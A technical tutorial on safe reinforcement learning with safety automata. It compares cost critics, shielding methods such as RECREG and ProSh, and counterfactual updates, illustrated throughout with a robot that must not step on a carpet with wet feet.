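# Learning safety costs over environment and automaton states: cost critics, counterfactual updates and cost shaping

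## The constrained problem, the safety automaton and their product

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate. Many safety rules concern a sequence of events rather than a single moment. For example, whether a robot breaks the rule "Do not step on the carpet with wet feet" when it steps on the carpet depends on where it has been before. An automaton, a machine with a few states, can run beside the agent, keep track of the rule and signal a cost when the agent breaks it. The agent then learns to predict future cost from the states of the environment and the automaton together. Reusing each observed step for every automaton state can speed up this learning, as can assigning some of the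 cost early, when the agent moves closer to a violation.

### The decision problem

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′, a reward r for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 on the fourth step adds 7.29 to the return.

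The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning estimates that function from experience. After each observed transition, the agent moves its old estimate part of the way toward a new target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

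The maximum runs over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. With α = 0.1, an old estimate of 4 and a target of 6 give a new estimate of 4.2. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Machines* that this procedure converges to an optimal policy when the estimates are stored in a table and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Q-learning is also off-policy, which means the agent can learn about the best policy from data produced by another policy, perhaps a partly random one.

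### The cost limit and its price

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Eitan Altman set out in 1999, adds a cost c for each transition and a limit d. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy and C(π) for its expected discounted cost. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) calls a policy feasible if it meets the limit. A constrained-optimal policy has the highest return among feasible policies. The paper also defines a Q-function for cost by replacing r with c in the Q-function for reward. A cost critic is a learned estimate of such a function.

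The usual method of solution turns the limit into a price. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common form:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

For a fixed Lagrange multiplier λ, the term λd is constant, which leaves an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λc. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, interpret λ as the penalty for violating the constraint. Merging reward and cost into one signal requires the same discount factor for both, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) state in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. This condition becomes important once cost has its own discounting rule.

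The agent adjusts the multiplier λ during training. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where Ĉ is the measured cost, d is the cost limit and η is a step size. The multiplier rises when the measured cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that a CMDP has the same optimal value as its Lagrangian dual, which replaces the constraint with a weighted penalty in the objective. In many other optimisation problems the two values differ. The proof assumes Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. No policy can satisfy this when the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative. In a finite CMDP the two values are still equal, because the problem is equivalent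 to a linear programme, and linear programmes do not need the condition.

### The wet-feet rule as an automaton

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) built a gridworld with a rule much like the carpet rule. Their robot has to reach a yellow recharging tile, and if it has stepped on a blue water tile, it must visit a brown drying tile before recharging. They point out that this rule is not Markovian because it requires remembering two bits: whether the robot is wet and whether it recharged while wet.

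A safety automaton holds this sort of memory. It is a deterministic finite automaton with a finite set of states, a start state, a set of possible labels, one or more violation states, and a transition function δ that gives the next automaton state for each current automaton state and label. A label is the set of facts relevant to the rule that are true at a given step. The designer supplies a labelling function L that computes the label from the environment state.

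The automaton for the carpet rule has three states and starts in "clean". In the table below, each row is a current state, each column is the label read, and each entry is the next state.

| | no label | water | mat | carpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **clean** | clean | wet | clean | clean |
| **wet** | wet | wet | clean | violation |
| **violation** | violation | violation | violation | violation |

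The automaton can never leave its violation state because, as Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) explain in *RECREG*, every run that breaks a safety rule has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no later behaviour can repair. The automaton recognises these prefixes, such as "water, then carpet". Its memory is finite, so it cannot track a rule such as "never cross the carpet wet more often than you have wiped your feet", which needs a counter without an upper bound.

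Since labels are sets, two facts may hold at once. If a mat lies on top of the carpet, a wet robot that steps there produces both "mat" and "carpet", and the automaton needs a way to choose between them. MASA's *Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)*, a documentation page for a software library, gives one convention, in which the automaton takes the first listed edge whose condition holds and stays where it is if none does. The order of the edges then determines whether that step dries the feet or breaks the rule.

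Designers can write the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and have software translate it into an automaton instead of drawing one by hand. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) do this in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, then extract the condition that keeps the agent safe in each automaton state. For the carpet rule, that condition would be "no carpet" in the wet state, and there would be no condition in the clean state.

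### The product

The environment and the automaton together form a larger MDP, the product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. One step has two parts. The environment moves from s to s′ by its own dynamics, and then the automaton reads the label of s′ and moves to q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), with no chance involved:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

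The automaton state does not affect the environment's next state, and counterfactual updates rely on this. Goodall and Belardinelli also have the automaton read the label of the initial state, so if a robot starts in a puddle, the automaton records it as wet from the start.

An example is a house with four squares: a puddle, a hall, a mat, and a carpet with the robot's charger on it. The robot starts in the puddle, which leads only to the hall. From the hall it can go to the mat or the carpet, and the mat leads back to the hall. Reaching the carpet ends the episode and gives a reward of 10. Every move succeeds. The cost is 1 when the automaton enters its violation state and 0 otherwise.

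| Product state | Action | Label read | Next product state | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (puddle, wet) | go to hall | none | (hall, wet) | 0 |
| (hall, wet) | go to mat | mat | (mat, clean) | 0 |
| (mat, clean) | go to hall | none | (hall, clean) | 0 |
| (hall, clean) | go to carpet | carpet | (carpet, clean) | 0 |
| (hall, wet) | go to carpet | carpet | (carpet, violation) | 1 |

Suppose the robot's policy depends only on the square it stands on. In the hall, it heads for the carpet with the same probability p whether its feet are wet or clean. Its feet are always wet on its first visit to the hall, so it breaks the rule with probability p. It can avoid this only if p = 0, but then it walks back and forth between the hall and the mat forever and never reaches the charger. A policy on product states can send the robot to the mat when its feet are wet and to the carpet when they are clean.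 The robot then never breaks the rule, and its return is 7.29 with γ = 0.9.

A looser limit only partly closes the gap. Suppose the limit on discounted cost is 0.09. A wet crossing on the second step costs 0.9, so p can rise to 0.1, and the policy that sees only squares earns about 3.3. A product policy that also crosses wet one time in ten, and otherwise takes the detour, earns 7.46. Goodall and Belardinelli make the general point that policies without memory may fail to meet the safety bound, or meet it but perform worse than they need to. Zhang and colleagues note that a history-dependent cost becomes strictly Markovian on product states, so ordinary Q-functions apply again.

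In the house example, the wet crossing is worth 9 − 0.9λ and the detour 7.29, where λ is the multiplier, so the two tie at λ = 1.9. Below that value the robot always takes the wet crossing, and above it always takes the detour. The constrained-optimal policy for the limit of 0.09 has to randomise between them. Kushwaha and colleagues mention randomised optimal policies in connection with several constraints, but one constraint is enough to require them here. At λ = 1.9 the penalised objective is 7.29 + 1.9 × 0.09 = 7.46, which matches the constrained optimum, as the duality result implies. However, every mixture of the two routes reaches the same score, including mixtures that break the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns more generally that the optimal multiplier may be uninformative about the optimal policy.

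Adding the automaton state makes the learning problem bigger. Four squares and three automaton states make twelve pairs, and the robot can reach six of them. A learner that treats (hall, wet) and (hall, clean) as unrelated has to learn the layout of the house separately for each automaton state.

### A cost that is almost always zero

Because the agent incurs a cost of 1 on entering violation and nothing afterwards, the total cost of a run is at most 1. Without discounting, the expected cost therefore equals the probability of breaking the rule. If the agent instead incurred a cost at every step in an unsafe state, the expected cost would only be an upper bound on that probability, by an inequality that Wachi and colleagues give. Discounting makes the expected cost underestimate the probability. With γ = 0.99, a violation after 100 steps counts for about 0.37, so a policy can look safer because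 it breaks the rule late. The cost limit also applies to an average over runs, which Goodall and Belardinelli consider often inappropriate where safety is critical.

The bigger practical difficulty is that the cost signal is sparse. Only one transition in the table above has a nonzero cost, and the share would be far smaller in a house of realistic size. Stepping into a puddle has zero cost, even though it makes the carpet dangerous, so an agent that has not yet broken the rule has received only zero costs.

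*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) illustrates this with a small counterexample. A safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, an unsafe one has reward 1 and cost 1, and the cost limit is 0. The agent plans with a learned cost model whose data never included the unsafe event, so the model predicts zero cost for both actions and the agent picks the unsafe one. The multiplier rises after every round because the real cost exceeds the limit, but the agent's behaviour never changes because the multiplier is applied to a predicted cost of zero.

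Sparse costs can also lead an agent to learn a needlessly conservative policy. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, observe that keeping violations rare can require a large penalty relative to the reward. The agent may then settle on such a policy early in training and explore slowly from there. One response is to spread the cost over the steps of a run while keeping its total the same, which gives the cost critic a better-conditioned target, according to *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026). Manganaris and colleagues replace the sum of costs with a network trained to classify whether a violation will occur.

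### From reward machines to safety costs

Automata became more widely used in reinforcement learning as a way to specify rewards. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads labels and outputs rewards. Their running example is an office robot that must deliver coffee without stepping on the decorations. They noted that reward machines can also express safety constraints. Their learning algorithm already used each observed step to update the Q-function of every machine state.

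Quint and colleagues applied automata to the costs in a CMDP. An automaton recognises forbidden sequences of events, and the agent sees the automaton's state along with its own observation. An extra term adds cost when the agent moves nearer to a violation and subtracts cost when it backs away. Goodall and Belardinelli later remark that counterfactual experiences and reward shaping, both familiar from reward machines, can also be used in their safety framework. MASA includes code for computing costs from any automaton state and for shaping them.

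Counterfactual updates train the critic on transitions that the agent never made, and cost shaping changes the cost that the constraint limits, so either could do harm. The questions are whether they leave the constrained-optimal policy unchanged and whether they reduce the number of samples the agent needs to find it.

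## Theory: what a cost critic on the product learns

The definition of "future cost" depends on how the agent is assumed to act after the present step and how much a late violation counts compared with an early one. Published methods make different choices about these, and the choice determines which constraint a critic can enforce. In the equations below, z = (s, q) is a product state, z′ is the next product state, and E is the average over possible next states.

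### The cost of the current policy

The critic that goes with a Lagrange multiplier assumes that the agent keeps following its current policy π. A Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values one step later, defines it:

Qπ(z, a) = E[ c + γ Σ π(a′ | z′) Qπ(z′, a′) ]

The sum runs over the next actions a′, whereas Q-learning would take a maximum over them. Zhang and Guo (2025) explain in *Safety Modulation* that the agent chooses actions for their reward and the costs follow from that choice, so the target has to average over the actions the policy would take.

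The robot crosses the carpet with wet feet one time in ten and otherwise dries them first, with γ = 0.9 as before. In (hall, wet), the critic's value is 1 for the carpet and 0 for the mat. Its value for leaving the puddle is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This is the policy's expected cost from the start, C(π), which the CMDP limits. With a multiplier λ, the agent prefers the action for which the reward value minus λ times the cost value is higher.

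This critic can enforce a limit on average cost, but it never rules out a particular action. Its correct values change whenever the policy changes, so its estimates always lag slightly behind them.

Zhang and Guo use the same critic without a multiplier. They add its estimate to the cost already incurred in the run and scale the reward by a weight that depends on the total. The weight is close to 1 while the total is well below the limit, 0 at the limit, and steeply negative above it. The total is slightly inconsistent because it counts past costs in full but discounts future ones.

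### The lowest cost within reach

A different critic assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible from the next step on:

Qmin(z, a) = E[ c + γ min Qmin(z′, a′) ]

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) defines it as the lowest discounted cost of any policy that begins with action a. It is 0 instead of 0.09 for leaving the puddle, because a robot with wet feet can still go to the mat. It is 1 for stepping from (hall, wet) onto the carpet, because no later action can undo the violation.

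The value shows whether the agent can still recover after an action, but not how much cost the current policy will incur. It naturally suits a backup policy, which always takes the action with the lowest value and takes over when the reward-seeking policy proposes something too dangerous. The correct values do not change when the reward-seeking policy does, so the agent can learn them off-policy, as in Q-learning.

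Many algorithms that use neural networks train two critics and use the smaller estimate, because reward estimates tend to come out too high. Doing the same for costs is less safe, because the smaller estimate can understate the cost. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore train their backup critic on a weighted mix of the smaller estimate and the average of the two.

### Late violations and eventual discounting

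Both critics discount future costs, so a policy can meet the cost limit even if it is certain to break the rule. With γ = 0.99, a certain violation after 300 steps has a discounted cost of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, which passes a limit of 0.05. A policy that breaks the rule on its first step in 6% of runs, and never otherwise, has a cost of 0.06 and fails. Minimising discounted cost would therefore favour a backup policy with the certain violation over one with the 6% risk. Raising γ to 0.999 doesn't fix this, because a certain violation still passes if it happens after about 2,995 steps.

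Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) describe the same problem with rewards in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*. Their agent has to visit an accepting state of the automaton infinitely often, and earns 1 at each visit. In their example, action A always succeeds but returns to the accepting state only every second step. Action B returns at every step but succeeds only with some probability, say 60%, and otherwise fails permanently. With γ = 0.99, ordinary discounting gives A a value of about 50 and B a value of 60, so the agent chooses B even though it fails 40% of the time.

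Their remedy, eventual discounting, multiplies by γ only for steps spent in an accepting state, so other steps are not discounted. Action A then has a value of 100, and B still has a value of 60.

Goodall and Belardinelli apply the rule to costs by discounting only in the violation state. They also charge a cost of 1 for every step that ends there, whereas the house example charged it only on entry. The Bellman equation becomes

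Q(z, a) = E[ c + γ(z′) min Q(z′, a′) ], where γ(z′) = γ if z′ is in violation and 1 otherwise

A run that breaks the rule costs 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), no matter when the violation happens, and a run that never breaks it costs 0. The optimal value is therefore

Q*(z, a) = p*(z, a) / (1 − γ)

where p* is the lowest probability of ever violating the rule that any policy can achieve after taking action a. With γ = 0.99, the certain violation after 300 steps now has a value of 100, the 6% risk has a value of 6, and a 5% limit on probability corresponds to a value of 5. The policy that minimises this cost is also the one most likely to stay safe forever.

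The factor 1/(1 − γ) does not change the ranking of actions, but a threshold on the critic has to account for it. If the agent incurs the cost only on entry, the value is p* itself. The convergence lemma in *RECREG* restates the cost so that it depends on the current state, while the discount still depends on the next state, so the value is γp*/(1 − γ).

Eventual discounting is only approximate for rewards. Voloshin and colleagues prove that (1 − γ) times the value differs from the probability of success by at most log(1/γ) times the average number of accepting visits in runs that eventually fail. With γ = 0.99 and five such visits, the error could reach 0.05. The corresponding error for safety costs is zero at every γ, because a run that never breaks the rule never visits the violation state.

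Eventual discounting makes convergence harder to prove. Under ordinary discounting, each application of the Bellman equation multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge from any starting values. Under eventual discounting, the factor outside the violation state is 1, so the error need not shrink. Suppose the robot's feet are now dry and the door to the carpet is locked, so that it can only walk between the hall and the mat. The equation then holds whenever the two squares have equal values. The correct value is 0, but 50 also satisfies the equation, and a table that starts at 50 stays there. At γ = 0.99, a value of 50 would mean a 50% risk in a house where no violation is possible.

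Goodall and Belardinelli's lemma therefore requires the table to start at zero. It also requires that the agent update every action in every product state infinitely often, that the learning rates sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, and that some policy can stay safe. They assert in the proof that the equation has a unique solution between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), but the locked house is a counterexample. The result still holds because the table starts at zero. In every state where the agent can remain safe forever, at least one action keeps an estimate of exactly zero. From any other state, every policy eventually reaches either a violation or one of those safe states, and standard convergence results cover that case. The argument does not apply to a neural network, which cannot hold its estimates at exactly zero.

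Eventual discounting also makes the multiplier harder to use. Reward keeps its ordinary discount, so the agent can no longer merge reward and cost weighted by the multiplier into one signal, and it needs a separate critic for each. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that when reward and cost have different discount factors, there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Suppose a move earns 10 but certainly breaks the rule, the penalty is 1.9 per violation, and the reward discount is 0.99. The move is worth taking at the start, but from step 166 onwards its discounted reward is below 1.9 while the penalty is unchanged. The best action in the same product state therefore depends on the time.

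### The chance of a violation within a horizon

Another way to avoid discounting is to look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli define a series of critics, one for each number of steps i already taken, up to a horizon H:

Qᵢ(z, a) = E[ max{ c, Qᵢ₊₁(z′, a′) } ]

Here a′ is the backup policy's action in z′, and the last critic in the series is zero. The maximum replaces the usual sum, so the value is 1 if the step causes a violation (c = 1) and the remaining risk if it does not (c = 0). The result Q₀ is the probability of a violation within H steps when the agent takes action a and then follows the backup policy. The agent can compare this probability directly with a risk threshold. Because the computation runs backwards from the horizon, it has a single solution, even in the locked house. However, the agent needs a separate table for every step of the horizon.

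The critic can enforce a limit on the risk of ever violating the rule only if the horizon H is long enough. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that some horizon exists within which every action that is too risky in the long run already exceeds the threshold. Their example is a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop and will hit it within a bounded time. A small, constant risk is harder to detect. A risk of 0.1% per step makes a violation certain eventually, but over 30 steps it adds up to only 3%. With a 5% threshold, the critic needs a horizon of at least 52 steps to reject it.

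As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting H to the largest distance from the automaton's start state to its violation state. That distance is two for the carpet rule, but the automaton can stay in "wet" for any number of steps. A robot sliding down a long ramp towards the carpet may therefore be unable to avoid a violation well before a two-step critic detects any risk.

### The smallest safety margin

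Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (ACQL), the method of Manganaris and colleagues, turns the scale around. Each step has a margin m, positive when the agent meets the safety condition of its current automaton state and negative when it does not. The margin can be graded, for instance by distance from the carpet while the robot is wet. The critic estimates the expected value of the smallest margin over the rest of the run, and it learns from the target

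γc min{ m, Q(z′, π(z′)) } + (1 − γc) m

where π is the current policy and γc is a discount factor for safety alone. The agent takes the action with the highest reward value among those whose safety value exceeds a limit L. Manganaris and colleagues set L to 0 for every task and count it as an advantage that nobody has to tune it.

Discounting can also make an unsafe action pass the safety check here. With margins of +1 and −1, a violation that is certain to happen k steps later has the value 1 − 2γcᵏ. At γc = 0.99 this is positive, and the action passes, once the violation is at least 69 steps away. Training therefore raises γc gradually towards 1. The convergence proof assumes that the safety critic learns fastest, the reward critic learns more slowly and γc changes slowest, so that the slower quantities can be treated as fixed when analysing each faster one. It also assumes finitely many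 states and at least one allowed action in each.

Even at γc = 1, a limit of 0 allows risky actions when outcomes are random. If the margin is −1 with a violation and +1 without one, and a violation has probability p, the expected minimum is 1 − 2p, so the limit allows any action with a risk below 50%. Capping the risk at 5% would require L = 0.9.

Graded margins cause a further error because the target takes the smaller of the present margin and an average over possible futures. Suppose the present margin is 0.2, and two steps later the run branches with equal probability, so that its smallest remaining margin is either 1 or −0.5. These average 0.25, so the critic's value is 0.2 and the action passes. But the true expected minimum is the average of 0.2 and −0.5, or −0.15, and half of the runs break the rule. The recursion is exact for graded margins when the environment and policy are deterministic,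 and for margins of +1 and −1 in general. ACQL therefore suits hard constraints in nearly deterministic settings better than it suits small risk limits.

The table shows the five critics' values in three situations, with γ = 0.99, a horizon of 50 steps, and margins of +1 and −1 with γc = 1. In the last column, the current policy will break the rule on its next step, although a safe action is available.

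| Critic | Unavoidable violation after 300 steps | 6% risk now, safe afterwards | Current policy about to violate, safe action available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost of current policy | 0.049 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Lowest discounted cost | 0.049 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Eventual discounting, times (1 − γ) | 1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Finite horizon | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Minimum safety (higher is safer) | −1 | 0.88 | −1 |

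### RECREG's two policies

RECREG trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise the cost under eventual discounting. At each step t, the task policy proposes an action, and a shield estimates the probability of ever breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and follows the backup policy from then on. If the estimate is below a threshold εₜ, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the backup policy's action.

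The method has three modes for obtaining this probability. The exact mode computes it from known transition probabilities. The model-based mode estimates those probabilities from visit counts, with a guarantee that holds once every action has enough visits. The model-free mode uses two safety critics: the one with eventual discounting selects the backup actions, and the finite-horizon one estimates the risk of relying on them. Using two critics also helps avoid underestimating that risk, because the finite-horizon critic evaluates the chosen action from a separate table instead of taking the minimum of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too low.

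An earlier method, Recovery RL, also has a task policy, a recovery policy and a learned safety critic. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, its critic evaluates the mixed policy, which is how the agent behaves with the shield in place, and this makes the shield overcautious. Suppose the robot may wait in the puddle or go to the hall, and the half-trained mixed policy still crosses the carpet wet 30% of the time. A critic of the mixed policy gives going to the hall a risk of 0.3, so the shield blocks it. A critic of the backup policy gives it a risk of 0, because the robot can always go to the mat.

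A more basic reason to prefer the backup policy is that learning the mixed policy's critic can go back and forth forever. Suppose a shortcut leads to a violation 4% of the time and otherwise returns the robot to where it started, next to an exit to permanent safety. The task policy always proposes the shortcut, and the threshold is 5%. If the shield allows the shortcut, the mixed policy takes it repeatedly until it violates the rule, so its risk is 1 and the shield should block it. If the shield blocks the shortcut, the mixed policy leaves by the exit, so using the shortcut once carries a risk of only 4% and the shield should allow it. No value of the critic is therefore consistent with the shield's decision. The backup policy's critic has a value of 0.04 whatever the shield decides.

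The example also shows the weakness of the backup critic. With a constant threshold of 5%, the shield would allow the shortcut every time, and after 50 uses the robot would have broken the rule with a probability of 87%. The backup critic measures the risk as if the agent took no more risks after the current step, whereas the mixed critic measures the risk the agent actually runs. RECREG therefore needs thresholds that add up to no more than the total allowed risk ε. In an episode of T steps, each threshold can be ε/T. For endless runs, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest thresholds proportional to 1/t² at step t. With ε = 0.05, the threshold is then about 0.03 at the first step and about 0.0003 at the tenth.

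### What the safety theorem guarantees

Goodall and Belardinelli's safety theorem guarantees that the shielded agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the task policy proposes, if the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε and the thresholds sum to at most ε. In the proof, they consider the last step on which the task policy acted. The remaining risk from there is below that step's threshold, and they add the thresholds of the earlier steps.

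This leaves out the risk from steps on which the backup policy acted. Let ε = 0.1, with thresholds of 0.01 for the first step and 0.085 for the second. Every action at the start carries an unavoidable 9% risk, so the shield has the backup policy take the first step. If the robot survives, the task policy proposes an action with an 8% risk, which the shield allows. Both conditions of the theorem hold, but the total risk is 1 − 0.91 × 0.92, or 16.3%, which exceeds ε. The argument does support a bound equal to the backup policy's risk from the start plus the sum of the thresholds. A designer can restore the guarantee by making the thresholds sum to ε minus that starting risk. If the backup policy has no risk from the start, the theorem is correct as stated.

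### How the task policy learns from rejected actions

A shield that replaces actions raises the question of what the task policy should learn from a rejection. Goodall and Belardinelli report that Recovery RL treats the proposed action as if the agent had executed it, so the task policy receives the reward of the replacement. If the shield mistakenly let a lucrative unsafe action through early in training, the task policy may go on proposing it. RECREG uses a safety-aware Bellman operator instead:

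(BQ)(z, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(z′, a′) ] if the risk of a is below εₜ, and 0 otherwise

A rejected action gets the value 0. In (hall, wet), the carpet is worth 0 and the mat 8.1, so the task policy learns to propose the mat by itself. Since γ is below 1 for rewards, the operator shrinks errors and so has a single fixed point.

Giving a rejected action the value 0 discourages it only if rewards are never negative, as the theorem assumes. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, a rejected action would have a higher value than every allowed one. The assumption fails in one of Goodall and Belardinelli's test environments, a media-streaming task with negative returns, unless the designer shifts the rewards. The operator also gives the value 0 to any state in which the shield rejects every action, although the backup policy would continue from there and might still earn reward. If the thresholds shrink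 over time, the set of allowed actions depends on the time step, which a table over product states does not include. A constant threshold such as ε/T avoids this dependence.

According to the convergence theorem, the task policy's Q-table converges with probability 1 in all three modes to the best values available under the per-step restrictions. Besides the conditions already mentioned, the shield's set of allowed actions must eventually become correct. This can fail if an action's true risk lies exactly on the threshold. The proof assumes that the agent tries every action infinitely often, but in practice, in the two modes that learn the risk, the shield prevents the agent from executing the actions it rejects. If the agent overestimates the risk of a harmless action, it may never gather the experience needed to correct the estimate.

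### Two meanings of "constrained-optimal"

RECREG is meant to find the policy with the highest return among those whose total risk is at most ε. The convergence theorem guarantees the highest return among policies that use only actions below the threshold at each step, and Goodall and Belardinelli claim optimality only in that sense in their conclusion. The two optima can differ.

The optimal policy under a cost limit may need to randomise, and a shield can prevent this. In the house with a limit of 0.09 on discounted cost, which allows a wet crossing in one run out of ten, the constrained-optimal policy had a return of 7.46. A shield that judges single actions gives the wet crossing a risk of 1 and blocks it every time, so the best return it permits is 7.29. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make the same point with a two-action problem whose limit is 0.5, where the optimal policy takes the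 costly action half of the time. A classic shield forbids that action, and so does a method that tracks the cost of each individual run, because any run that includes the action exceeds the limit.

The other is timing. Suppose an episode has ten steps, ε is 0.05, and a valuable shortcut with a 4% risk is available once. An even split allows 0.5% per step, so the shield rejects the shortcut even though the total risk would have stayed within ε. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a less wasteful scheme that keeps a running budget, subtracts only the immediate risk of each step, and divides the remainder by the probability of surviving that step. After the shortcut, the remaining budget would be (0.05 − 0.04)/0.96, or about 1%. But the task policy receives only the product state, not the remaining budget, so it cannot save risk for a better opportunity later. They also mention ProbShield, which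 divides risk among the possible next states and preserves the overall optimum, but requires a more complex set of actions.

ProSh, the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, includes the remaining budget b in the state. The policy proposes a probability and a budget for each action, and the shield raises each budget to at least the action's lowest reachable cost. If the average t of these budgets exceeds b, the shield uses the backup action with probability (t − b)/(t − m), ignoring discounting, where m is the lowest cost after the backup action. In (hall, wet) with b = 0.1, a policy that always proposes the carpet has t = 1 and m = 0. The shield then sends the robot to the mat 90% of the time and lets it cross wet the other 10%, which is the constrained-optimal policy.

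Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this approach can reach the overall optimum in deterministic environments. When the next state is random, ProSh gives every possible next state the same spare budget on top of its lowest reachable cost. The best policy might allocate more to states where taking risks brings more reward, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave learning such a division to future work.

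### How critic error becomes cost

All these guarantees depend on estimates, and ProSh has an explicit bound for what happens when the estimates are wrong. Let Δ be the largest error in the critic of lowest reachable cost. If the starting budget b₀ is large enough to cover the estimated lowest cost from the start, the expected discounted cost of the shielded policy is at most

b₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

The budget update at each step uses two of the critic's values, one for the action taken and one for the state reached. Each can be off by Δ, which gives the factor of 2, and the discounted sum over all steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). The paper also gives versions with slightly different constants, but the error term is proportional to Δ/(1 − γ) in all of them.

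Small errors in the critic can therefore weaken the guarantee considerably. With γ = 0.99 and every estimate within 0.001 of the truth, the extra term is 0.2, so a budget of 0.05 guarantees only that the expected cost is below 0.25. Keeping the extra term to 0.01 would require estimates within 0.00005 of the truth. For a rule that can cost at most 1 per run, an error of 0.005 already makes the bound uninformative, because the extra term alone is 1. These are worst cases, in which the errors at every step add up in the same direction.

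The bound also applies to discounted cost, so the certain violation after 300 steps would still fit within a budget of 0.05. Without discounting, the same step-by-step argument would give an extra term of about 2TΔ for an episode of T steps. RECREG's threshold is similarly sensitive. If the risk estimates are too low by Δ, each step can admit up to Δ of extra risk, so with Δ = 0.001 the extra risk over 100 steps can reach 0.1. ProSh's training procedure allows for such errors by starting each run with a budget somewhat below the limit. This reduces the agent's return somewhat, and the margin has to be largest early in training, when the critic is least accurate.

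## Theory: when one transition can update every automaton state

At each step, ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the agent's current product state. A robot that has often crossed the carpet with clean feet has therefore learned nothing about crossing it with wet feet, and can learn only by breaking the rule. Counterfactual updates avoid this problem by using each observed transition to update the estimates for every automaton state.

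### The published algorithm for rewards

Toro Icarte and colleagues call their method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). The designer's program determines how the machine responds to a label, so the agent can also compute how it would have responded from any other machine state. If s is the environment state and u the machine state, one step works as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action a using its estimates for (s, u), with an occasional random action, and observes the next environment state s′.
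2. It computes the label of the transition.
3. For every non-terminal machine state ū, it computes the next machine state ū′ and the reward r̄ that the machine would have output.
4. For each ū, it moves Q(s, ū, a) part of the way toward r̄ + γ max Q(s′, ū′, a′). If s′ or ū′ is terminal, the target is r̄ alone.
5. The real machine moves on from u, and the agent continues from there.

In the published pseudocode, CRM adds two lines to ordinary Q-learning on the product. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office, but enters the office without any. From this step, ordinary Q-learning learns that the office is a poor place to look for coffee. CRM also learns that the robot would have completed the task there if it had been carrying coffee.

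The group's earlier algorithm kept a separate Q-function for each machine state. With tables, the two algorithms make identical updates.

### The same updates for costs

For a safety automaton, let q̄ be the automaton state that the agent supposes it was in. The observed label gives the next state q̄′ = δ(q̄, L(s′)), and the cost c̄ is 1 if q̄′ is the violation state and 0 otherwise. The learner skips q̄ = violation, because no further cost can follow when the agent pays only on entry. It then updates

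Q(s, q̄, a) ← Q(s, q̄, a) + α [ c̄ + γ V(s′, q̄′) − Q(s, q̄, a) ]

where V is the value of the next product state. For the critic of the current policy, V is the average of Q(s′, q̄′, a′) over the actions the policy would take there. For the critic of the lowest reachable cost, it is the minimum over a′. The critics with eventual discounting and with a finite horizon need only their own targets in place of this one.

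Suppose the robot has dried its feet and now steps from the hall onto the carpet, where the episode ends. All estimates are 0, and the learning rate α is 0.5.

| Supposed automaton state | Next automaton state | Cost | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean (the real one) | clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wet | violation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The robot broke no rule and incurred no cost, but its estimate for crossing with wet feet has risen to 0.5. The estimate is 0.75 after a second clean crossing and above 0.99 after seven. The increase also affects estimates for earlier actions. If the robot leaves the puddle in the next episode, and its policy gives crossing with wet feet a probability of 0.1, the target for leaving the puddle is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045.

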